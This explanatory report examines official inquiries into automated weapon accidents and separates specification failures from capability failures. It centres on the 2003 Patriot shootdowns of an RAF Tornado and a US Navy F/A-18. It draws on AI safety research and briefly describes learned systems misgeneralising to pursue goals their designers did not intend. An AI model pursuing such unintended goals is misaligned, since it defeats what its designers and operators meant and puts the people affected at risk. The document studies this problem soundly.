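# Specification and Capability Failures in Official Inquiries into Automated Weapon Accidents

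## What is the difference between a specification failure and a capability failure in a weapon?

An automated weapon uses computers for some or all of the steps between spotting an object and firing at it. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile and the Harpy family of loitering munitions, all of which can select and attack a target without a human under defined conditions. These weapons sometimes attack the wrong target. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a US Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in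 on a radar's transmissions) on 22 March 2003 and shot it down, killing its crew of two. Armed forces call an attack on their own side fratricide. This one resulted from misidentification, which means taking a friendly, civilian or harmless object for a hostile one.

An official inquiry can explain the error in two broad ways, as a capability failure or a specification failure. In a capability failure, the instructions were right but the system could not carry them out because of a sensor limit, a defect or insufficient accuracy. In a specification failure, the system followed its rules, objective or settings, but those were wrong for the situation. A better radar can fix a capability failure, but it only helps a weapon with wrong instructions follow them more reliably.

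### From detection to firing

Either kind of failure can occur at several points in an engagement. The U.S. Army (2020) field manual on air and missile defence describes an engagement as a fixed sequence of actions. For the study of accidents, that sequence can usefully be divided into six steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide and engage. In an invented case that shows how these steps connect, a missile battery guards a port beside a military airfield.

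The battery's radar picks up an echo 69 kilometres out. Detection means only that something of possible military interest is in the air. The crew contributed to this step earlier, by choosing where to put the radar and which way to point it. The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, the record of one object's position, speed and height over time. So far the crew has seen only a symbol moving on a screen. The object, Track 417, is moving at 230 metres per second, at a height of 1,200 metres, straight towards the port, and will arrive in five minutes.

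Next the software classifies the object by comparing its track with the classification criteria, the conditions a track must meet to be labelled as a given type. In the invented battery, a cruise missile is anything that flies at 200 to 300 metres per second, below 1,500 metres and on a course within ten degrees of a defended site, and does not reply to an electronic query. An engineer or a planner set those numbers long before the track appeared. Track 417 meets all four conditions, so its symbol changes to that of a cruise missile.

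Identification determines which side an object belongs to. The Army manual treats classification as part of identification, but separating them is useful because "fast and low" describes a type of flight and is little evidence of allegiance. The main tool for determining allegiance is identification friend or foe (IFF). *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, describes how it works. A ship or ground station sends a special signal towards an aircraft. If the aircraft is friendly, the signal triggers a transmitter on board, and the coded reply puts a symbol on the radar display.

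A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter is silent too. According to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a summary from the Pentagon's test office, the newer encrypted version, Mode 5, positively identifies friendly platforms that carry the equipment, and other techniques have to supply the rest. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote a 1991 Navy training text that warns that the IFF equipment may itself be at fault and recommends getting as many aircraft as possible onto the contact. If there is no time for that, the text says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule, rather than the equipment, determines how the crew interprets silence.

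The rules of engagement are the orders governing when a crew may fire. In the invented case, the crew may fire at any track labelled as a cruise missile once it comes within 30 kilometres of the port, unless headquarters has marked it as friendly. Under the U.S. Army manual, the officer who runs air defence for the whole theatre writes such rules, not the battery's commander. That officer also controls the "weapons control status". Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight" only at what it has positively identified as hostile. The consequences of an unanswered IFF query therefore depend on the control status, even when the equipment behaves identically.

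Track 417 crosses the 30-kilometre line about 170 seconds after detection. The operator, who has a little over two minutes before it reaches the port, fires. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes what happens next in a real battery. The computer in the control station sends a launch command to the launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio and steers the missile near the target. The missile's seeker then picks up the target while the ground radar illuminates it, and the fuse arms close to the intercept point.

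### What the modes change

How much the crew does depends on the mode. Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement, so a crew can leave identification to the software and do the firing itself. Kahn and colleagues compare these settings with the equivalent settings in Aegis.

| What the software does | What it leaves to the crew | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|---|
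| Displays the track with its speed, position, IFF result and emissions | Labelling the track friend, unknown or hostile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels the track | Checking the label | Automatic identification | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines |
| Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Starting the engagement | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine |
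| Fires at tracks that meet set parameters | Halting the engagement | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

The word "doctrine" can confuse readers of Aegis documents, where it means a stored rule that the software executes. Elsewhere, it means a force's established teaching on how to use a weapon, including how far crews should rely on its automatic functions.

In the invented battery, manual identification would have made an operator weigh the speed, the height and the missing reply, and the operator might have noticed that track 417 was lined up with the runway. In semi-automatic engagement, the same operator sees a symbol already labelled "cruise missile" and has one action left to take. In automatic engagement, the battery launches at 30 kilometres unless somebody stops it. All three modes use the same classification criteria, so a bad criterion is present in each, but the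 modes differ in how much chance a person has to catch it.

### A first test

Track 417 was a friendly jet returning home. Its loss could have been a capability failure or a specification failure, depending on facts not yet given.

Suppose the jet replied to the query correctly, but a cracked cable kept the reply from reaching the battery's computer, or the jet was at 3,000 metres, but the radar measured its height wrongly. Either would be a capability failure, because the instructions would have spared the jet if the equipment had carried them out.

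Now suppose that nothing was broken. Pilots in this force switch off their IFF transmitters over enemy territory to avoid detection, and their orders are to switch them on again 20 kilometres from the port. The battery's orders let it fire once a jet is within 30 kilometres. The pilot obeyed, the radar measured correctly, the software applied its criteria and the operator followed the rules of engagement. Yet between 30 and 20 kilometres from the port, every returning jet that is low enough and fast enough is a legitimate target. This is a specification failure, caused by a mismatch between two sets of orders that each look sensible alone.

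A first test for telling the two apart is to ask whether the accident would still have happened if every part had worked exactly as specified. If so, the specification was at fault. Otherwise, some part fell short of its instructions, which is a capability failure. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, states the principle behind this test as a lesson for air defenders: "automatic systems will work within the parameters given to them".

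The test is only a first step, because it gives a misleading answer when both kinds of failure are present. Suppose the jet's transmitter had failed in flight. With a working transmitter there would have been no accident, so the test indicates a capability failure. But transmitters do fail. If one flight in two hundred returns without a signal and the airfield handles four hundred flights a day, the battery will encounter an average of two such friendly aircraft daily, and a rule that permits firing on any aircraft without a signal makes no allowance for them. Running the test again with the known breakdown rate counted as part of the situation corrects the answer by showing that the rules fail as well.

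The phrase "as written" leaves open which text is meant, so an investigator has to choose a standard before the test's answer means much. If the standard is the code, almost every accident is a specification failure, because a computer executes its code, errors included. If it is the weapon's overall purpose, which is to shoot down enemy missiles and nothing else, every accident becomes a capability failure. The test is useful between these extremes, when the standard is the technical requirements, classification criteria, rules of engagement and procedures that engineers, commanders and trainers actually issued.

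### Two origins of the distinction

Engineers drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 description of validation as asking "am I building the right product?" and verification as asking "am I building the product right?" An engineer verifies a system by comparing it with its requirements, and validates it by comparing those requirements with what its users need. The hypothetical battery with the conflicting orders would pass every verification check, and only validation could have exposed the problem.

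The match with the two kinds of failure is close but not perfect. A radar may meet every requirement in its contract and still be unable to measure height accurately in a dust storm, because none of them covered dust storms. If that radar misjudges a jet's height, the weapon has had a capability failure, since its instructions were right but its sensor was inadequate, even though the radar passed verification.

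AI safety researchers draw a similar distinction. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning agents. Each world has two scores: a reward, which the agent sees and learns to increase, and a hidden score that measures what the designers really want. The researchers call a problem one of specification if the two scores differ, and one of robustness if they agree but the agent can still go wrong, for instance because its surroundings have changed since training.

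In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind added a third heading. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, the announcement of their post, lists the three as specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference, describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does, before and during operation.

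*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) turns the three headings into types of accident, which are closer to what an investigator needs. In a specification failure, the system works toward something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause a malfunction. This is narrower than a capability failure, which also includes faults under normal conditions, such as a cracked cable. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. In a weapon, examples would be a display that hides the reason for a label, or a halt button that operators have only four seconds to press. These flaws don't put the wrong label on a track but let it go uncorrected, so an inquiry may find an assurance failure alongside either of the other two.

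DeepMind has since adopted a different scheme for its own planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The older division is more useful for accident investigation because it sorts failures by where the fault lies.

The engineering and AI traditions describe much the same gap. In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, Alexander (2018) noted DeepMind's terms for it, the "ideal" and "revealed" specifications, and added that the problem is not confined to machine learning or even to software. Machine learning does change what a system can be checked against. A Naval Postgraduate School report notes that traditional software safety checks a program against a specification of how it should behave, while an AI system's specification is often implicit. A learned system,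 whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote, can also misgeneralise, which means that it stays competent in new conditions but pursues something its designers did not intend.

### Where inquiries look

Inquiries usually separate the immediate cause of an accident from its contributory factors, which are the conditions that made it more likely. They look for both in the sensors, the classification logic, the operators' trust in the machine, and doctrine.

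Capability failures typically occur in sensors, including IFF equipment. An investigator can often find out whether a sensor worked by testing it or reading its recorded data.

Classification logic can fail in either way. It is a capability failure if a programming error makes the software misapply its criteria, and a specification failure if the criteria themselves include friendly jets. Whether criteria are adequate depends heavily on the operating envelope, the conditions for which a system was designed and tested. Arnold and Toner warn that AI systems are especially likely to malfunction in settings that differ, even subtly, from those they were designed for. Rule-based weapons have a similar problem. With no change to the code, criteria that worked perfectly on a test range over open sea, with no friendly traffic, may be dangerous next to an airfield.

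Failures that involve operators' trust in the machine are harder to classify. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction from the machine. They also describe the opposite fault, a bias against the machine. An operator who fires at track 417 within two seconds, without calling headquarters, may have broken a procedure that required the call. In that case, the human part of the system did not work as written. But if the training taught operators to fire at once and trust the symbol, the operator followed it correctly, and the fault lies with whoever designed the training.

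Nearly every failure in doctrine, rules of engagement, airspace procedures and standing orders is a specification failure, and these choices vary more than the hardware does. Kahn and colleagues found that the US Army and Navy run systems with very similar automatic functions on opposite principles. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy assigned several sailors to identify a single track on Aegis, who could do this by hand even with the automatic functions on.

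## Did the Patriot that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 do what it was programmed to do?

The evidence gathered by the Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry indicates that the Patriot did what it was programmed to do. The Tornado, serial number ZG710, met the conditions under which the Patriot computer labels a track as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew fired within its rules of engagement. The equipment that broke was on the aircraft, but the Board did not attribute the loss to that failure alone. The Ministry of Defence's May 2004 summary lists eight contributory factors, most of which are choices people had made about how to program the battery, train its crew and route aircraft past it.

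The Board had good evidence, including the aircraft's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The US Army was running its own investigations at the same time and shared information openly.

### The engagement

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, still 22 March in Britain, ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Ground crew had found its encrypted IFF working before the engines started. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the aircrew ran their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The pilot then began to descend. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, describes the manoeuvre as a combat landing, in which an aircraft stays high until it is close to the airfield and then dives towards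 the runway. A newspaper report in the AI Incident Database puts the start of the descent at 23,000 feet.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot units had no air defence role in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. As ZG710 descended, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. An IFF query got no response. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched a Patriot missile. It hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and instantly killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

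### The eight contributory factors

The right-hand column of this table applies the four places where inquiries look for causes to the Board's list.

| Factor | What the Board found | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were too broad for Iraq | Classification logic |
| Patriot rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a mislabelled friendly aircraft | Doctrine |
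| Patriot firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms | Operators and doctrine |
| Autonomous battery operation | Without its communications equipment, the crew saw only part of the air picture | Equipment and planning |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no codes for one of the two IFF modes in use | Equipment set-up |
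| ZG710's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | Sensors and equipment |
| Aircraft routing and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the Patriot batteries were | Planning |
| Orders and instructions | Guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading | Doctrine |

"Autonomous" in this list means that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), a news report on the RAF's briefing, says that the battery had reached Kuwait only a month earlier. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could talk to battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery was short of equipment, but McCarthy points out that letting it operate in that state was a deliberate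 decision, made so that it could protect nearby troops.

The Board thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have led the crew to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF. According to The Cove, this is partly because the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew with the full picture could have known that the track with no IFF response was one of a pair of friendly aircraft. McCarthy judged that the radio relay could not make up for the missing view because it was too slow for the crew to ask headquarters about one track during what looked like a missile attack.

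It is harder to tell whether the missing IFF codes contributed to the accident. Coalition aircraft used two modes over Iraq, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because the battery had no data link to receive them. McCarthy regards Mode 1 as a lost double-check, which is right only if the Tornado could still have answered in that mode. The Board thought the aircraft most likely did not respond because its power supply had failed, and UPI describes the failure as complete. If the transponder had no power, it could not have answered in either mode, and loading the codes would have made no difference. The Board found only that the missing codes made the accident more probable.

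### How broad should the criteria be?

The Patriot's computer was programmed to classify a target as a hostile missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The battery's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and ZG710 met them as it began its descent. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Board considered that the criteria "should have been much tauter, based on the ...".

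The criteria are broad because the US Army places Patriot units all over the world, as McCarthy notes, and an anti-radiation missile that the computer fails to recognise can destroy the radar and kill the people near it. These missiles differ in how they fly, so each type that the criteria cover widens the range of flights that count as a missile, and a wide enough range will include a jet diving towards a runway. Narrower criteria protect the jet but risk missing a real missile that flies in an unexpected way. McCarthy recommends criteria that are neither too broad nor too narrow, which is hard to dispute but gives a commander little help in choosing them.

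How broad the computer's criteria for identifying a missile should be depends largely on how many real missiles the enemy is likely to fire. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 of them, or 205 flights, had a silent transponder. If broad criteria fit one in 50 of those silent flights, the computer would label about four friendly aircraft as missiles. Narrower criteria that fit only one in 500 would cut the expected number to less than a half, but suppose they also miss one real missile in ten. The narrower criteria would then spare nearly four aircraft the wrong label even if the enemy fired no missiles, but they would let two missiles through if it fired twenty.

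UPI reported that Iraq was unlikely to attack with anti-radiation missiles in March 2003 because no Iraqi aircraft were flying, and that the Patriot had no Iraq-specific data to reflect this. The extra breadth therefore gave the battery little protection, while many friendly aircraft were flying nearby.

According to McCarthy, the crew could have typed narrower criteria into the system by hand, and battalion headquarters could have told them to do so over the radio relay even though the data link was down. The Board's summary does not mention this. If McCarthy is right, the hardware could have applied better criteria but nobody supplied them, which is a clear specification failure.

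John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the 2003 shootdowns at the request of an Army general. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a history of the Army's work on fitting the system to its crews, Hawley (2007) describes Patriot differently, as unreliable. A series of operational tests had already shown that its engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and crew training did not cover it.

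Whether Patriot's inability to reliably tell aircraft from missiles counts as a capability failure depends on the standard. Patriot fell short of that general task, but it correctly applied the criteria in its computer, which ZG710 met. The Board's finding is more useful for this accident because the Board identified the particular instruction that led Patriot to label the jet a missile and said what should have replaced it.

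### From label to launch

The missile label was dangerous because, under the self-defence rules, it was enough to entitle the crew to fire. The Cove states that the battery was under "weapons tight", so an unanswered IFF query alone would not have entitled them to do so. But the lack of an answer helped to produce the missile label, so an order that normally protects unidentified aircraft did not protect ZG710.

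The British government acknowledged this gap on the day the summary came out. Caplin (2004), the defence minister announcing the findings to Parliament, listed among the contributory factors rules of engagement that were too weak to stop a battery from mistaking a friendly aircraft without working IFF for a missile. He also said the immediate cause was a misidentification that the battery made "in following its self-defence rules of engagement".

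### A reply or a delay

The Board named two changes that could have saved the aircraft, and they point to different kinds of failure.

One was a Mode 4 reply from the transponder, which the Board concluded without qualification would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. This points to a capability failure, since under the rules ZG710 would not have been engaged if its equipment had worked. The Board ruled out external damage and found that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose. Investigators then discovered that some power failures in the Tornado's IFF might not show up in the cockpit, so the crew could have set every switch correctly without knowing that the IFF was not replying.

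Nobody knows exactly when the transponder failed. An RAF Regiment missile unit regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and logged no fault with ZG710, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. According to UPI, radar units that tracked the raid later reported that the IFF had not worked once the aircraft was airborne. If so, those units had information for much of the flight that could have saved the crew, but it never reached them. McCarthy recommends investigating further why no unit reported the lack of IFF responses before the aircraft came in to land.

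The Board also found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. The aircraft would then have survived, even with a dead transponder and overly broad criteria, because it would have matched those criteria only for a while. On this account, the fault lies in the firing doctrine and the training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This is a specification failure, because the crew did what it had been taught to do. Hawley (2017) makes the same point in *Patriot Wars* about the crews in both of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

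Waiting has the same drawback as narrowing the criteria, since a crew that waits to see whether a missile changes course may be killed if the missile is real. How reasonable it would have been to wait depends on how much time the crew had, and accounts differ. The Board gives the crew about a minute, and Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which includes the interceptor's flight. The Board's figure probably deserves the most weight because the Board had access to the witnesses and the recorder. If Hawley's is right, the crew had almost no opportunity to wait, and the people who wrote the doctrine bear more of the responsibility.

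BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that Andrew Walker, the coroner at the Oxford inquest, found that the crew had been inadequately trained and criticised the siting of the battery so close to a busy flight path. The Board had called the crew "fully trained", but it faulted the training for covering generic threats rather than Iraqi ones. These findings conflict less than their wording suggests, because the crew had met the Army's standard but had not been prepared by it for a friendly jet with the wrong symbol.

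### Central Command's account

US Central Command, which ran the war, announced the findings of its own investigation on the day the British summary appeared. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's transponder. The crew had fired in perceived self-defence, in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

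The British and American findings agree that the Tornado's transponder was silent, that the Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile and that the Patriot crew followed its orders. Central Command's published account attributes the misclassification to the broken transponder and cites the rules of engagement only to show that the crew obeyed them. The British Board of Inquiry also asked whether the classification criteria and the rules were adequate. An investigation that has to decide whether to punish anyone may well stop once it has established that the crew followed its orders.

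The first test for telling the two kinds of failure apart favours Central Command. It attributes the loss to a broken IFF set, not to a rule that treated silence as evidence of hostility, because ZG710 would have landed if every part had worked as specified. But the airspace planners knew that transponders fail, and had written procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had stopped working. Those procedures required the aircrew to know about the failure, and the cockpit warning did not cover every way the equipment could lose power. If a silent friendly aircraft is treated as a normal condition, the test gives a different result, because ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for its return, the battery's computer applied its criteria, and the battery's crew obeyed their rules, yet they still launched a missile.

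Counting the lack of a transponder reply as evidence of a missile made sense, because a missile has no reason to carry a friendly transponder. But when a friendly jet's transponder fails, only its flight profile can distinguish it from a missile, and the Board found the flight-profile criteria too broad. Central Command's explanation is therefore true but incomplete. The transponder failure led to a misidentification because the criteria left so little else to prevent one.

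The battery fired on ZG710 because the jet's transponder was broken, but the criteria and the rules would have put any other silent jet on the same descent in the same danger. A new power supply would have saved that aircraft but would not have protected the next one to lose its IFF. The accident was therefore a specification failure in the Patriot, while the capability failure was in the Tornado.

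The fixes addressed both the British aircraft and the Patriot. The head of RAF Strike Command called for every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and for a Tornado cockpit warning that would work in all failure modes. UPI reported that the RAF would fit a newer IFF system to 67 Tornados by the end of 2004 and to all its aircraft by 2007. The Board had no authority over the American system, so it sent its full report to the US investigators and asked British liaison officers to follow up on the American response. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) listed improvements since the war, including software to better identify and classify airborne objects and satellite radio links for battalion headquarters.

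Commanders in the field had already changed how Patriot units operated. Hawley recalls that after the loss of ZG710, the units put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Within two weeks, a Patriot operating under that arrangement shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire on their own decision, even in self-defence.

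## Why did the review of the 2003 Patriot incidents blame the way the whole system was operated?

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Its task force considered the loss of ZG710 together with the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 less than two weeks later and an attack by a US Air Force F-16 on a Patriot radar. The Board warned that in such incidents "there is often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Even without knowing which part, if any, had broken, the task force could see that the Army had set Patriot up to fight off a heavy missile attack and then used it in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

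### The Navy F/A-18

Shortly after midnight on 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's summary of the incident, published 20 months later. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's coordination centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later Echo Battery, closer to the front, detected the jet and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the troops they were defending. Two Patriot interceptors destroyed the jet and killed White.

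Central Command found that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the batteries had the same kind of radar and software, and the coordination centre was working from their reports. Suppose each battery has a one in a thousand chance of mistaking a given jet for a missile. If the batteries err independently, two of them will both be wrong about the same jet one time in a million. But if the second battery shares half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong one time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

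Accounts differ on what the coordination centre ordered. The Washington Post reports an order to launch two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary itself, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two interceptors then launched. Patriot launchers were by then on standby. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had been with the battalion earlier in the war, cites unnamed sources who said that bringing Echo's launchers out of standby set off an automated launch. If they were right, an order only to get ready would have been enough to cause the launch.

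Central Command also found that staff had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it gave no details and disciplined nobody. It did not explain why a jet had looked like a ballistic missile. This is harder to understand than the Tornado's misclassification, because a diving jet can resemble some anti-radiation missiles, but a ballistic missile climbs far above a jet's usual height and falls much faster than a jet flies. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said that Patriot should have been able to distinguish a jet from a ballistic missile.

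According to Riggs's sources, Echo's crew could have called up the track's speed by pressing one more tab on the display, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles further south, Alpha Battery's screens began to show White's companion as a ballistic missile too. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and used it to check the flight data. They held fire, and the second F/A-18 got home.

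### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

The F-16 incident happened on 24 March, between the two shootdowns. A Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on to the jet, and the pilot responded with an anti-radiation missile that disabled the battery. Nobody was hurt. Coyle told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a missile battery's radar was tracking the aircraft but may have thought the battery was Iraqi.

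Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* adds that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic to take cover, and that the radar had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. If so, nobody was at the controls to correct the software's error before the F-16's pilot misidentified the battery.

### Missiles that were not there

Patriot crews had been seeing false missiles for weeks before these incidents. At a camp in Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers follow what their screens showed as an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Some false tracks were mislabeled friendly aircraft, but more often nothing was there. Commanders told Riggs they had never seen such tracks before Kuwait, and Raytheon's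 on-site trainer could not reproduce them for practice.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed that one radar could cause another to register a false target, or "ghost". A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a second radar of the same type is working nearby, its pulse can bounce off the same aircraft and reach the first radar slightly after the first radar's own echo. The first radar then registers a ghost further away in the same direction. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* works through a delay of a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and because a radar halves the round trip to get the distance, the ghost appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

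The extra distance also changes the ghost's apparent height and speed. If a jet is 15 kilometres from the radar and nine kilometres up, its ghost would appear 30 kilometres away along the same line of sight, and so 18 kilometres up. As the jet crosses the radar's view, the ghost seems to move about twice as fast because it appears twice as far away. Postol calculated that for some aircraft heights and radar spacings, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

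Postol called this a guess. Riggs's sources said that Echo's screen showed White's jet as a missile that several batteries were tracking, and that it did not resemble any earlier false track. Two radars in different places should see false tracks in different places, so the simplest version of the idea does not easily explain why several batteries agreed on a single track. The idea does have some support from the Army. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the command in charge of Patriot in the war reported that electronic signals had interfered with each other on the crowded battlefield, and that this could have contributed to the loss of the US fighter.

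The published explanations for the F/A-18's loss vary widely in how well anyone has established them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Two batteries and the coordination centre took the jet for a missile | Central Command's finding |
| Staff broke the procedure for readying the launchers | Central Command's finding, with no published detail |
| The launch came before anyone checked the track's speed | Unnamed sources cited by Riggs |
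| Electronic interference confused the radars | An Army command considered it possible |
| Neighbouring Patriot radars created a ghost | Postol's hypothesis |
| Patriot's software was prone to misclassifying tracks | Operational tests cited by Hawley, which show a general weakness but not what happened to this jet |

Better evidence may not exist, because Riggs found that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working, so investigators could not replay what the crews had seen. The British Board of Inquiry had a data recorder from the Tornado and could identify the criteria that the aircraft met. There is no public account of which criteria the F/A-18 met, or of whether the radar data that the software compared with them was correct. A ghost or a software error would be a capability failure. But John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, said in MIT Technology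 Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. If so, the deployment took the radars outside their operating envelope, and a planner could have prevented the failure without changing the equipment.

The Army also had a warning before the invasion, when a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks. An internal lessons report quoted by Riggs concluded that sharing this experience could have minimised the problem. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper (Douglas, 2003), also records that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell each other about the anomalies they were seeing. It adds that soldiers knew little about where Patriot's set-up data came from or how it affected the system's behaviour in combat.

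### The Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, but its public summary lists three shortfalls. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". The Board was not surprised, because Mode 4 had done badly in many training exercises, but it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Coyle's explanation, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, was that the Pentagon had not given IFF the importance it gave "big-ticket, high-visibility programs".

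Part of the trouble came from using so much of the equipment at once. According to an Army lessons-learned briefing described by Government Executive, so many units queried aircraft transponders in earlier tests and exercises that the transponders became overloaded and jammed. Adding a battery can therefore make every other battery's IFF less reliable, even if each set works on a test bench. More batteries also mean more opportunities for error. The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units, and its aircraft made about 41,000 individual flights. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been almost 2.5 million encounters, and one fatal error per million encounters would have caused two or three shootdowns. Most units never saw most flights, but the Board also put the possible number of observations in the millions. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would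 protect them without depending on IFF.

The coalition's sensor systems also exchanged too little data. AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis ships covered the same airspace as Patriot, and commanders tended to assume that the systems exchanged and matched their tracks. The Board found that the communication links and the means of matching tracks were "simply not there", which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". The F/A-18 case shows that the source of shared data also matters. Echo's contact with its coordination centre, which had a report from another Patriot battery, only spread the error. An AWACS crew that had tracked White's jet on a different kind of radar could have contradicted the missile label.

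The remaining shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy, together with the procedures, displays and software built around it. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. The Board said this design "would be needed for heavy missile attacks". When dozens of missiles arrive together, a crew cannot study each track, and people die if it hesitates. But in 30 days of fighting in Iraq, only nine missiles threatened the areas Patriot defended, and nearly everything else in the air was friendly.

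A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Board's report had validated that the system performed as designed. That may well be true of the operating philosophy, and if so, it supports this diagnosis, perhaps unintentionally. A weapon designed for one kind of war can perform as designed in another and still kill the wrong people, which makes this a specification failure. The spokesman's claim is much less convincing for IFF, and nobody has shown that it holds for whatever caused the system to classify White's jet as a ballistic missile.

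### How a rare error became 18% of engagements

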